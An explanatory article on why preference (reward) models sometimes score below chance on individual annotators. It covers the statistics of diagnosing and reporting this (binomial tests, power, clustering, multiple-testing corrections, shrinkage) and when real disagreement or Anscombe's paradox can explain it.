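# Preference models that score below chance on particular annotators: what it means, how to diagnose it and how to report it

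## What does it mean for a preference model to score below chance on one annotator?

A preference model, also known as a reward model, is a program that gives a numerical score to a response from an AI system. To train one, chatbot developers ask people, called annotators, to read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. Each recorded choice is called a comparison. From many thousands of comparisons, the model learns to give higher scores to the kind of response that people pick. Developers then use the scores to train the chatbot, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or to choose the best of several drafts. The preference model's errors about what people prefer can therefore affect the chatbot's behaviour.

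Most of these models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Here the responses take the place of the competitors. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The model's predicted choice is the response with the higher score, regardless of the gap. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves this choice unchanged.

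*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a wrong prediction. A simulated user who likes literary writing was given two answers to a question about job hunting, one in rhyming verse and the other a sober numbered list, and chose the verse. A preference model scored the verse 3.77 points below the list, which by the formula gives the user's choice a probability of about 2%. In an accuracy score, this error counts the same as one in which the rejected answer scored only slightly higher.

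Per-annotator accuracy is the share of one annotator's held-out comparisons in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the annotator chose. With no ties, a coin flip would get 50%, which is the chance level. Researchers keep the held-out comparisons out of training because a model could have memorised the answers to the ones it was trained on. A model could also memorise which response wins if the same response text appeared on both sides of the split, so *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) holds out whole turns of a conversation, and whole prompts in its synthetic data.

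### 50% and 35%

A score of 35% is worse than 50% for an annotator whose chatbot depends on the model, but it gives us more information about the annotator.

A model's true rate on an annotator is how often it would agree with that annotator over an unlimited supply of fresh comparisons. If the true rate is 50%, the model's verdict on a pair doesn't help predict the annotator's choice. If it is 35%, the verdict does help, because predicting the opposite is right 65% of the time. When the annotator is equally likely to choose either response, a verdict carries about 0.07 bits of information about the choice at a true rate of 35% or 65%, and none at 50%. An observed rate of 35% on twenty comparisons, however, may be due to chance.

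Both figures are also averages over whatever the annotator judged. A model that predicts someone's preferences correctly 80% of the time on coding questions and 20% of the time on political ones will score 50% on an even mix, although anyone who knows the topic can use its verdicts to predict that person's choices. So a score at chance does not prove that the model's verdicts are uninformative about a person, and a score of 35% need not mean that the person tends to disagree with the model on every topic.

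A true rate below chance is surprising if human choices follow the formula. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions under which they would. Every response has a single fixed utility given the prompt, and each annotator adds a personal bias to that utility. The difference between the two biases in a comparison is a fresh random draw from the same logistic distribution for every annotator and pair. An annotator then picks the response with the higher utility with probability sigmoid(|gap|). This probability is never less than one half, so its average over all of one person's comparisons can't be either.

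It follows that a model that had learned the true utilities could not have a true rate below chance on any annotator. If a model does have one, some part of that picture is false. The annotator may repeatedly depart from the common scale in the same direction, which would reflect a taste rather than random error. The model may have learned the wrong scores, or the data file may not contain the choices the annotator made. Carelessness alone is an unlikely explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the common practice of giving each annotator a "rationality" parameter to represent how consistent their choices are, but random inconsistency can only pull a score towards 50%, not below it.

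### How an average hides the annotator

If a model predicts nine annotators' choices perfectly and a tenth's with 40% accuracy, and each annotator has the same number of held-out comparisons, its mean accuracy is 94%. Most people would call that excellent, but the mean would be the same if the model scored 94% on every annotator.

Overall accuracy can hide a below-chance annotator even more when annotators contribute unequal numbers of comparisons. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy as the share of correct predictions over all test comparisons together, a natural definition that gives more weight to annotators who contribute more. If a model correctly predicts all 990 comparisons from nine annotators but only four of the ten from a tenth, its overall accuracy is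 99.4%.

Zhao and colleagues found a less extreme case. They adapted the DSP dataset, which has responses to each prompt in several styles, and simulated 500 users who each prefer one style. Of these users, 60% preferred academic responses, 25% preferred business ones, and the remaining 15% were split evenly among three rarer styles. A standard Bradley-Terry model trained on all users' comparisons together scored 71.67% overall, with 78.76% on the two common groups and 31.47% on the three rare ones. The overall figure is the weighted mean of the other two, so readers can't tell from it that reversing the model's predictions would make them more accurate for the rare groups, which contain roughly one user in seven. Because these are group averages for simulated users whose tastes the researchers chose, they show that below-chance scores can happen but not how often they happen with real people.

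A preference model that knows nothing about an individual person usually still predicts their choices better than chance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that general reward models reach 70–75% accuracy on its benchmark without seeing any user profile, and suggests that this is because what an individual wants from an answer often coincides with what nearly everyone wants, such as clear structure. Scores on other datasets of human choices can be lower. On PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries, Lee and colleagues report about 60% for a standard model. Using only the part of their model that all users share, Eldagla and colleagues get 63% on PRISM and 70% on Community Alignment, a larger dataset from five countries.

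How unusual an annotator must be to score below chance depends on the model's average accuracy. If the average is 60%, the annotator's score must be more than ten points below it. On simulated users from the PersonalLLM benchmark, where the same kind of model averages about 90% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, the gap must be more than forty points. A below-chance score can therefore describe someone slightly less typical than most or someone who wants the reverse of what everyone else wants.

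### Two kinds of failure to generalise

People often describe a below-chance score as a failure of generalisation, meaning that the model learned something from its training comparisons that does not hold on the new ones. That is true almost by definition, but it covers two different situations, depending on whose comparisons the model learned from.

A pooled model learns from everyone's comparisons without information about who made them, so it can predict a particular annotator's choices only if what it learned from other people also applies to that annotator. Lee and colleagues give the simplest case in which it doesn't. User A prefers a formal response to a casual one, user B prefers the casual one, and a shared model averages the two signals until the responses have nearly equal scores. Because the model ranks each pair the same way for everyone, it must be wrong about one of the two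 users each time, and more data from the same two people will not help. If formal tastes are more common in the training data, the model scores formal responses higher and its accuracy on user B falls below 50%.

So when preferences conflict, "the model fails to generalise to this annotator" and "this annotator disagrees with the people the model learned from" describe the same fact, and it would be a mistake to treat them as rival hypotheses.

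A preference model can score one response well above another even when annotators disagree about which is better, unlike in the formal-and-casual example, where the scores were nearly equal. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models gave similar score gaps on pairs that divided annotators and pairs on which annotators largely agreed, even when the models were trained on every annotator's labels. A large gap is therefore not evidence that a particular annotator shares the model's preference.

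A personalised model takes the annotator's identity or past choices into account. Lee and colleagues divide each user's comparisons into a reference set, from which the model infers the user's taste, and a separate target set, on which it has to predict the user's choices. They also report results separately for users who were present in training and users new to the model. Because both sets come from the same person, differences between people do not explain why the model would use someone's past choices to predict their next ones and score below chance. The model may have had too few past choices, or it may have inferred the wrong preferences from them. The person's tastes may also have changed, a possibility that Zhao and colleagues list among the limitations of their own work, which assumes stable tastes.

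Eldagla and colleagues distinguish the two situations using a linear model, which represents a user's taste as a reward direction, a vector of weights on the features of a response. They test how well three directions predict a user's held-out comparisons: one fitted to the whole population, one fitted to another user chosen at random, and one fitted to the user's own past comparisons. On 60 synthetic users with deliberately opposed tastes, the population direction was 52% accurate, barely better than chance, while the users' own directions were 91% accurate. On PRISM and Community Alignment, a user's own direction did about as well as another user's. This is a null result for one method with modest amounts of data per person, and the paper does not conclude that the participants had no individual tastes.

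A personalised model can also behave like a pooled one. Zhao and colleagues tested three personalised methods on the rare-style users in DSP, for whom the pooled model scored 31%. VPL, which infers a hidden taste variable for each user, also scored 31%, and GPO, which learns to predict from a handful of examples, scored 34%. P-RLHF, which gives each user a learned code as extra input, reached 70%. All three had access to information about the user. In the paper's explanation, common preferences supply most of the training signal, so a model that can treat users differently may still learn the majority's taste. For the users of VPL and GPO, the most likely reason for the low score is still the conflict between their preferences and the majority's, and personalisation has not resolved it.

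Memorising its training comparisons lowers a personalised model's accuracy on new ones towards 50%, but a score below 50% requires a pattern that is reversed on the new comparisons. LoRe, an earlier personalised method that Eldagla and colleagues used for comparison, reached 99.5% on its training comparisons and still scored 61% on held-out ones from Community Alignment. The simplest version of their own model shows how a reversal could arise. It gives each user a single weight on one shared direction, and a negative weight inverts every prediction for that user. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits. If a few unrepresentative choices produced a negative weight for an annotator who agrees with the crowd, and whose choices the shared direction would predict with 65% accuracy, the model's accuracy on that annotator would drop to 35%.

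The likely cause of a true below-chance score therefore depends on whether the model is pooled or personalised. If a pooled model does well on most people, the first explanation to consider is that this annotator's preferences conflict with theirs, though the score alone doesn't establish that. For a personalised model, it helps to compare its score with a pooled model's score on the same annotator. If both are below chance by about the same amount, the personalisation has probably had little effect. If the pooled model scores well and the personalised one does not, the problem is probably in what the personalised model inferred about the annotator.

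A below-chance score has four possible explanations, and more than one can apply to the same annotator. The score may be bad luck, which is plausible when an annotator has few held-out comparisons. The median PRISM user in Eldagla and colleagues' test set has only 15. The annotator may want something different from the people who supplied the training data. The model may have learned a shortcut that fails on this annotator's comparisons. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives the example of favouring longer or more polite responses. Finally, the pipeline may be faulty. Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the public code for LoRe that had raised held-out accuracy from about 59% to about 98%. An error that swapped the chosen and rejected responses in one annotator's held-out comparisons would instead turn a score of 59% into 41%.

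## How many comparisons does it take to show that a score is really below chance?

A pooled model that was equally good at predicting everyone would still score below 50% on many annotators by luck, because most annotators have few held-out comparisons. For example, the PRISM test set that Eldagla and colleagues used has 1,029 annotators with a median of 15 comparisons each, and pooled accuracy on it is about 63%.

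Suppose the model's true rate is 63% for every annotator, each has exactly 15 comparisons, and the comparisons are independent. The number of correct predictions then follows the binomial distribution:

P(k correct out of n) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here p is the true rate and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of n. With n = 15 and p = 0.63, the probability of 7 or fewer correct is 14.9%. So if the model had this same true rate on all 1,029 annotators, it would still score below 50% on about 150 of them. The standard deviation of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), or 12.5 percentage points here, so a score of 50% is only about one standard deviation below the true rate.

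Neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain recordings have met the same problem with scores above chance. In *Machine Learning*, an article for *Discover* magazine, Neuroskeptic describes simulations in which Etienne Combrisson and Karim Jerbi gave classifiers pure noise and often got accuracies above 50%, because the samples were small. To correct for this, they replaced the 50% threshold with one that depends on the sample size.

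### Testing one annotator

For a single annotator, a binomial test gives the probability of a score this low or lower if the true rate were exactly 50%. With 15 comparisons, that probability is 0.018 for 3 or fewer correct and 0.059 for 4 or fewer. At the usual 5% level, the score is therefore significantly below chance only if the model gets 3 or fewer right, which is 20% or less. Annotators in PRISM have between 8 and 32 comparisons, and the cutoff rises from 1 correct at 8 comparisons to 10 correct at 32.

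Audiologists use the same lower threshold in hearing tests where the patient picks each answer from a fixed list. According to *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a score significantly below chance may mean that the patient is faking hearing loss or that there is a systematic technical or procedural error. For both patients and preference models, a score below the threshold makes guessing an implausible explanation but doesn't show what caused the score.

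Showing that an annotator is unusual is much easier than showing that the model's true accuracy on them is below chance. Suppose the model gets 5 of 15 comparisons right for one annotator. If its true accuracy were 50%, it would get 5 or fewer right 15% of the time. If its true accuracy were 63%, as it is for the average annotator, that would happen only 1.9% of the time. So there is some evidence that this person differs from the average annotator, but very little that reversing the model's verdicts would predict their choices better than a coin flip.

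A confidence interval shows the same uncertainty more directly. The textbook interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem and works badly on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, implying complete certainty. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval. For 5 correct out of 15, the Wilson interval runs from 15% to 58%.

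### How many comparisons are enough?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect that is really there. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of comparisons needed is approximately

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (0.5 − p)]²

where p is the true rate below 50%. The distance from 50% matters most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a similar formula for comparing two language models, and in his example it takes about 969 questions to detect a difference of three points.

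| True rate on the annotator | Comparisons needed for 80% power | Power with 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 620 | 4% |
| 40% | about 150 | 9% |
| 33% | about 50 | 22% |
| 25% | about 23 | 46% |

No annotator in the PRISM test set has as many as 50 held-out comparisons. Community Alignment has more data per person, but the 200 annotators whom Eldagla and colleagues sampled from it average only about 45 held-out comparisons each. So for most people in these datasets, a score that is not significantly below 50% is weak evidence that the true rate is 50% or higher.

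Testing is difficult partly because accuracy discards information. With 15 comparisons, a cutoff of 4 correct is slightly too lenient for a 5% test, so the cutoff has to be 3, which makes the test stricter than 5%. In *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection*, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2021) give this discreteness as one possible reason why tests based on accuracy had less power than ordinary statistical tests in their simulations. A test that also uses the size of the model's score gaps might do better here, but it has to assume that those sizes mean something for this annotator.

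### Comparisons that share a prompt

The calculations so far assume that comparisons are independent, but in PRISM they often aren't. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant to hold six conversations. After the opening prompt, the participant saw up to four responses from different chatbots and rated each on a sliding scale. The highest-rated chatbot then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each later turn.

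A researcher can turn these ratings into comparisons by pairing the favourite response from the opening turn with each of the other three. If the preference model badly underrates that favourite, this single error will probably make it get all three comparisons wrong. Later turns in the same conversation are about the same topic, so errors on them may also be correlated.

Survey statisticians measure the damage with the design effect, a formula from Leslie Kish that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, restates:

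design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the average number of comparisons in a cluster, such as a turn, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If an annotator's 15 comparisons come from five turns with three in each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the 15 comparisons give about as much information as 7.5 independent ones. With the same design effect, detecting a true rate of 40% takes 300 comparisons instead of 150.

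In the extreme case, the model gets all of a turn's comparisons right or all of them wrong, so the annotator supplies only five independent results. Three correct out of 15 then amounts to one correct turn out of five, and the probability of scoring that low or lower by chance is 19% instead of 1.8%.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each cluster to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. But the method needs many clusters. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50 and warns that the standard errors are too small with fewer, while a single PRISM annotator may have only five or ten turns in the test set. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors failed on small samples, and that only a Bayesian model giving each cluster its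 own accuracy had the right coverage at every size they tried. A cruder option is to keep one randomly chosen comparison per turn, or per conversation if errors are correlated across whole conversations. This discards data but makes the binomial test close to valid.

### Testing a thousand annotators at once

Researchers usually compute the model's score for every annotator and then look at the lowest ones, rather than testing a single annotator chosen in advance. If the model's true accuracy were exactly 50% for all 1,029 annotators, it would still get 3 or fewer of 15 comparisons right for about 18 of them, and each of those scores would look significant in isolation.

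The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. With 1,029 tests, the threshold becomes 0.00005. If the model gets none of an annotator's 15 comparisons right, the p-value is 0.00003, which is below the threshold. If it gets one right, the p-value rises to 0.0005, which is above it. An annotator with only 8 comparisons can't meet the threshold even if the model gets them all wrong. Detecting a true rate of 40% with 80% power at this threshold would take about 560 comparisons per annotator instead of 150.

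The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the annotators it flags. It works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/1,029, the next with 0.05 × 2/1,029, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is below its threshold, and flag that annotator and everyone before them.

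With 15 comparisons each, the procedure would flag the annotators with 2 or fewer correct if there were at least 76 of them. If nobody's true rate were below 50%, luck would produce at most about 4 such scores, roughly 5% of 76. Flagging everyone with 3 or fewer correct would require 362 such annotators.

The correction has to count every annotator the researcher examined, not only those in the write-up. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing language models, applied this rule to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. He corrected for all 36 possible pairs, although he was interested only in the eight gaps between neighbouring ranks. Three of those eight gaps were not significant, even with 14,042 questions.

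### Shrinking small-sample scores

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, prefer fitting one model to all the groups together over applying a Bonferroni correction. Bonferroni leaves each estimate unchanged and requires stronger evidence, while the joint model moves the estimates towards each other. An extreme score from a small sample moves the most, because luck is the most likely explanation for it.

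For accuracies the standard version is the beta-binomial model. It assumes that the annotators' true rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. The mean is a/(a + b), and a larger sum a + b means that people differ less. The best estimate of one annotator's true rate is then

(a + number correct) / (a + b + number of comparisons).

As an invented example, a beta prior with a = 22.05 and b = 12.95 has a mean of 63% and a standard deviation of about 8 points. If the model gets 5 of an annotator's 15 comparisons right, the raw score is 33% and the shrunken estimate is (22.05 + 5)/(35 + 15), or 54%. This estimate gives the annotator's own data a weight of 15/50 and the group mean a weight of 35/50. With 50 of 150 right, the same raw score would shrink only to 39%.

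The shrinkage also changes the probability that this person's true rate is below 50%. If we assume beforehand that every true rate is equally likely, a score of 5 out of 15 puts that probability at 89%. Taking the other annotators into account lowers it to about 28%. Even a score of 3 out of 15, which was significant in the binomial test, shrinks to an estimated true rate of almost exactly 50%.

Shrinkage appears to work on real annotators. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) fitted a line for each of 1,394 PRISM participants to predict the participant's ratings from a reward model's scores, then shrank the lines towards the population's. For 77% of participants, the shrunken line predicted held-out ratings better than the unshrunken one. A negative slope means that a person's ratings fall as the model's scores rise, so it would be the counterpart of a below-chance score. After shrinkage, only one participant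 had a negative slope.

In the invented example, about 60 of the 1,029 PRISM annotators have true rates below 50%, but only about one would have a shrunken estimate below 50%, because shrunken estimates vary less than the true rates do. Neither Bonferroni nor Benjamini–Hochberg would be likely to flag anyone. Shrinkage is a good way to estimate one person's rate, but the fitted beta curve is better for estimating how many people are below chance. It puts about 6% of annotators there.

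### Retesting the lowest scorers

A researcher might instead collect new comparisons from the annotators whose scores were below 50%. This is sensible, but most of the scores will rise even if nothing about the annotators has changed.

If the true rate is 63% for everyone, the 150 or so people who scored below 50% averaged 43% the first time. On 15 fresh comparisons they will average 63%, and only about 23 of them will fall below 50% again. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It happens because the researcher selected these people partly for their bad luck, which doesn't carry over to new comparisons.

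Real differences between annotators weaken the effect but don't remove it. In the invented example where true rates vary by 8 points, about 195 people score below 50%. They average 41%, but their expected average on new comparisons is 56%. Their gap from the group mean shrinks from 22 points to 7, so about 30% of it remains. This matches the weight that the shrinkage formula gave to a person's own 15 comparisons.

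The same reasoning can be checked with batting averages, which also measure successes in a limited number of tries. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (2008) estimated each player's underlying ability from the early part of the 2005 season by several methods, many of them forms of shrinkage, and tested the estimates against the rest of the season. Researchers could run the same test on annotators by splitting each person's held-out comparisons into two sets, one for estimating and one for testing, though with 15 comparisons both sets would be small.

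The test must use only the new comparisons, because adding the old ones would bring back the bad luck that got the annotator selected. With a separate retest, the correction for multiple testing covers only the people retested. For 20 candidates, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, and about 110 new comparisons from each would give 80% power to confirm that a true rate of 33% is below chance. This all assumes that the model never trained on those comparisons. Cross-validation, which rotates the same data between training and testing, can itself bias scores below chance.

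### Do the annotators differ at all?

We can learn a good deal about the group from 1,029 sets of 15 comparisons, even though 15 are too few to learn much about one person. If everyone's true rate is 63%, luck alone should give the scores a standard deviation of 12.5 points. If the observed standard deviation is clearly larger, the annotators probably differ. Subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance gives an estimate of the variance in true rates. Raj estimates the spread of his slopes in the same way, setting the result to zero if it is negative.

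In the invented example, the scores would have a standard deviation of 14.7 points instead of the 12.5 expected from luck alone. That makes the variance 39% larger, and with this many annotators the standard error of the variance ratio is only about 4%. Even a true spread of 4 or 5 points would usually be detectable. So a dataset can contain strong evidence that annotators differ but not enough to identify a single one whose true rate is below 50%.

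Clustered comparisons can produce the same excess spread, because they make each person's score more variable even if all the true rates are equal, so the expected spread has to include the design effect. Annotators may also differ for reasons other than taste, such as choosing less consistently or asking questions on which the model does badly for everyone.

The same spread in true rates can also leave different numbers of people below chance. Suppose the true rate is 30% for 20 of the 1,029 annotators and just under 64% for the rest. The standard deviation of the true rates is then about 4.7 points. A beta distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about four people below 50%, most of them only slightly below. The number of very low scores helps somewhat to distinguish the two cases. With 15 comparisons per annotator, about seven annotators would get 3 or fewer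 correct in the first case, and about two in the second.

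## When does real disagreement put an annotator below chance?

When an annotator has enough held-out comparisons to rule out bad luck as the reason for a low score, disagreement with other people can explain a true accuracy below 50%, but only if the annotator disagrees with them very often. Someone who disagrees with the majority on 30% of comparisons has fairly unusual tastes, but a model that always predicts the majority's choice will still be right about that person 70% of the time.

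### Opposing the majority more often than not

If a model always predicts the majority vote, its accuracy on an annotator equals the annotator's majority agreement, the share of comparisons on which their choice matches that vote. This accuracy is below 50% only if the annotator disagrees with the majority on more than half of the comparisons.

Actual preference models also make mistakes about the majority. Let m be the share of comparisons on which the model picks the majority's choice, and d the share on which the annotator opposes the majority. The model is right about the annotator when both side with the majority or both go against it. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's dissent, then

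accuracy = m(1 − d) + (1 − m)d = ½ + ½(2m − 1)(1 − 2d).

As long as the model predicts the majority better than chance, this score is still below ½ only when d is above ½. The model's mistakes bring the score closer to 50%. If an annotator opposes the majority on 65% of comparisons, a perfect predictor of the majority would score 35% on that annotator, and one that predicts the majority correctly 75% of the time would score 42.5%.

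The condition can fail if the model's mistakes are related to the annotator's dissent. Suppose an annotator agrees with the majority on 60% of comparisons, and the model predicts the majority correctly on 80%. If all of the model's mistakes are on comparisons where the annotator agrees with the majority, its accuracy on this annotator is only 40%. Of the 60 points of error, 40 come from the annotator's dissent and 20 from the model's mistakes about the majority.

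### How different must two tastes be?

Linear preference models can help us see what kind of taste produces disagreements, which we can't learn by counting them. These models score a response with a weighted sum of its features, such as length or formality. Let w be the model's reward direction, and suppose the annotator's choices also follow a weighted sum, with direction v.

For a pair of responses A and B, let x be the features of A minus the features of B. The model predicts A if w·x is positive, and the annotator chooses A if v·x is positive. We can work out how often they agree as follows:

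1. Only the part of x that lies in the plane containing w and v affects either choice, so we can ignore everything else.
2. In that plane, the model's verdict flips along the line perpendicular to w, and the annotator's choice flips along the line perpendicular to v. These two lines cross at the same angle θ that separates w from v.
3. The model and the annotator disagree when x points into one of the two wedges between the lines. Each wedge covers θ degrees, so together they cover 2θ out of 360.
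4. If the feature differences follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which spreads them evenly in all directions, x is equally likely to point anywhere in the plane. The chance of disagreement is then 2θ/360.

This gives

accuracy = 1 − θ/180°.

The accuracy falls below 50% only if the angle is more than 90 degrees. To see what that means for a person's tastes, imagine that the model gives equal weight to four features, and that the annotator gives them the same weights but with some of the signs reversed:

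| Features reversed | Angle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 100% |
| One of four | 60° | 67% |
| Two of four | 90° | 50% |
| Three of four | 120° | 33% |
| All four | 180° | 0% |

An annotator who wants the opposite of what the model rewards on half of the features scores exactly at chance. To score 33%, an annotator must want the opposite on three quarters of them.

A preference model also scores about 50% on an annotator whose taste is unrelated to its own. If we represent tastes as directions in a space of a hundred features, two random directions are usually within about six degrees of perpendicular, which gives an accuracy of 47–53%. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example using film reviews, in which simulated annotators preferred positive text regardless of length in 80% of the data and short text regardless of positivity in the rest. The researchers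 trained one preference model on all the data and used it to train GPT-2, a small language model, which then wrote positive text that was longer than the minority wanted. A preference model that rewarded only positive text would score about 50% on that minority, provided that length and positivity are unrelated in the test pairs. Because such a model ignores their taste rather than opposing it, the harm to them would not show up as a below-chance score.

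The assumption that differences are evenly spread matters a lot. Suppose a model gives equal weight to correctness and length, and an annotator values correctness just as much but prefers short responses. The angle between their weights is 90 degrees, so the accuracy is 50% if responses vary equally in both features. If responses vary three times as much in length as in correctness, the accuracy drops to about 20%. If they vary three times as much in correctness, it rises to about 80%. The annotator's taste is the same in all three cases, so the accuracy changes only because of the choice of response pairs. When the features vary independently, this can be accounted for by multiplying each weight by the feature's standard deviation before measuring the angle.

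For the personalisation dataset *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025) collected eight answers to each prompt from strong chatbots, so that obvious differences in quality would not settle the choice. That is sensible for studying taste, but it removes many of the comparisons on which nearly everyone would agree. A preference model will therefore tend to score lower on an unusual annotator with such a dataset than with one that pairs good answers with bad ones.

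### Random slips

People sometimes click on the wrong response or choose carelessly. Let a be the model's accuracy on the choices an annotator would make without slips, and let e be the rate at which the annotator slips and chooses the other response. The model is right if it predicted the error-free choice and there was no slip, or if it predicted the wrong choice and a slip made it right:

observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + e(1 − a) = e + (1 − 2e)a.

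The distance from 50% is therefore (1 − 2e) times what it would be without slips. If e is below one half, slips shrink the distance but can't change its sign. With a slip rate of 10%, an accuracy that would be 30% without slips becomes 34%, and one that would be 70% becomes 66%. A slip rate above one half would mean that the annotator usually records the opposite of what they want, which is more than ordinary carelessness.

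The formula assumes that slips are as likely on comparisons the model gets right as on those it gets wrong. If one group has more slips than the other, the score can cross 50%. Suppose the model would match 45% of an annotator's error-free choices, and the annotator slips on 5% of those comparisons but on 25% of the others. The observed accuracy is then 56.5%, which is above chance despite a real disagreement. This could happen if the annotator slips mostly when two responses seem about equally good, and the model also does badly on those pairs.

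Slips are one reason to expect real people's scores to be closer to 50% than simulated users' scores. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) suggest in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that human consistency probably doesn't exceed 90%, while simulated users are perfectly consistent by construction. If a simulated user with a score of 35% slipped 10% of the time, the score would rise to 38%, and it would take over 50% more comparisons to show that it is below chance.

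### Can most people be below chance?

It seems obvious that most people can't disagree with the majority most of the time, but they can. This is Anscombe's paradox, which, as *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) explains, Elizabeth Anscombe introduced. It only takes five annotators and three comparisons:

| Annotator | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with majority | against | against | 33% |
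| 2 | against | with majority | against | 33% |
| 3 | against | against | with majority | 33% |
| 4 | with majority | with majority | with majority | 100% |
| 5 | with majority | with majority | with majority | 100% |

Each pair has a three-to-two majority, but three of the five annotators disagree with the majority on two out of three pairs. A model that always predicted the majority would score 33% on each of those three annotators.

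On every comparison, at least half of the annotators agree with the majority, so average agreement with the majority across comparisons can't fall below 50%. If everyone judges the same comparisons, the average across annotators is the same. In the example, both averages are 60%.

The average also limits how many people can be below chance. Let M be the average size of the majority, and s the share of annotators whose majority agreement is below 50%. These annotators agree with the majority less than half of the time, and the others agree at most all of the time, so M must be less than s/2 + (1 − s), or 1 − s/2. Rearranging this gives

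s < 2(1 − M).

If the majority on each question includes 90% of annotators on average, fewer than 20% of annotators can be below chance. If it includes 75% on average, fewer than half can be. The 75% case is called the Rule of Three-Fourths, which *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) credits to Wagner. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) proves a version for weighted votes. Anscombe's paradox, in which more than half of annotators are below chance, is also impossible if every pair of annotators disagrees on less than about 41% of the questions, according to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*. In general, the paradox is possible unless there are very few annotators or questions.

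If a model scores below chance on most annotators, their dissent from the majority could explain it when the majorities are narrow, but not when they average 75% or more. If the model's average accuracy over all annotators is below 50%, the model can't be predicting their majority.

These limits apply only when the annotators judge the same comparisons and the majority is computed from their own votes. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so there is usually no majority vote to compare them with. A model trained on one population can also score below chance on nearly everyone in another if the two populations want opposite things.

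### One dissenter and an evenly divided crowd

Dong and colleagues define minority users as those whose majority agreement is below 50%. They calculated majority agreement for two datasets of simulated users, and the results show that the amount of disagreement in a dataset is a poor guide to whether any user is below chance.

The first dataset is a version of PersonalLLM with eight users. At least one user disagreed with the majority on 87% of the items, but usually only one or two did, and 30% or more of the users disagreed on only 16% of the items. Users' rates of agreement with the majority ranged from 33%, for User 8, to 93%.

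The second dataset, P-SOUPS, contains opposing preferences about a response's expertise, informativeness and style. These preferences combine in eight ways, and Dong and colleagues used six users. Every item divided the users, and on 98% of items at least 30% of users opposed the majority. But each user agreed with the majority 51% to 59% of the time, so none was a minority user.

This is because P-SOUPS has no stable majority for a user to oppose. If all six users judged every item, these figures imply that they split three against three on about half of the items or more. The users who agree with each other also change from one item to the next, so their opposing tastes nearly cancel out in a pooled model. Dong and colleagues' pooled model, trained on majority votes, scored 49% on P-SOUPS on average. Separate models for each user reached 80%, so the users' tastes were easy enough to learn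 individually.

Real disagreement therefore puts an annotator below chance only when a large majority consistently takes one side and the annotator consistently takes the other. User 8 fits this description. The pooled model scored 35% on User 8, close to the 33% that a perfect predictor of the majority would get.

### What personalisation recovered for User 8

Dong and colleagues then tried several ways of telling the model who the user was. The table gives the results for User 8 and for the other seven users.

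| Method | User 8 | Mean of the other seven | Lowest of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 35% | 77% | 58% |
| User's ID added to the prompt | 36% | 79% | 69% |
| VPL | 35% | 77% | 58% |
| Personalized RM | 57% | 88% | 83% |
| Separate model for each user | 71% | 82% | 73% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% | 46% |

The separate model's 71% is good evidence that User 8's choices follow a pattern and that the pooled model had learned something close to the opposite. It is a less impressive result for personalisation, because reversing the pooled model's predictions would have been right 65% of the time. Personalized RM, which learns a code for each user alongside a shared model, had the best average of any method, but it did worse on User 8 than reversing the pooled model's predictions would have done.

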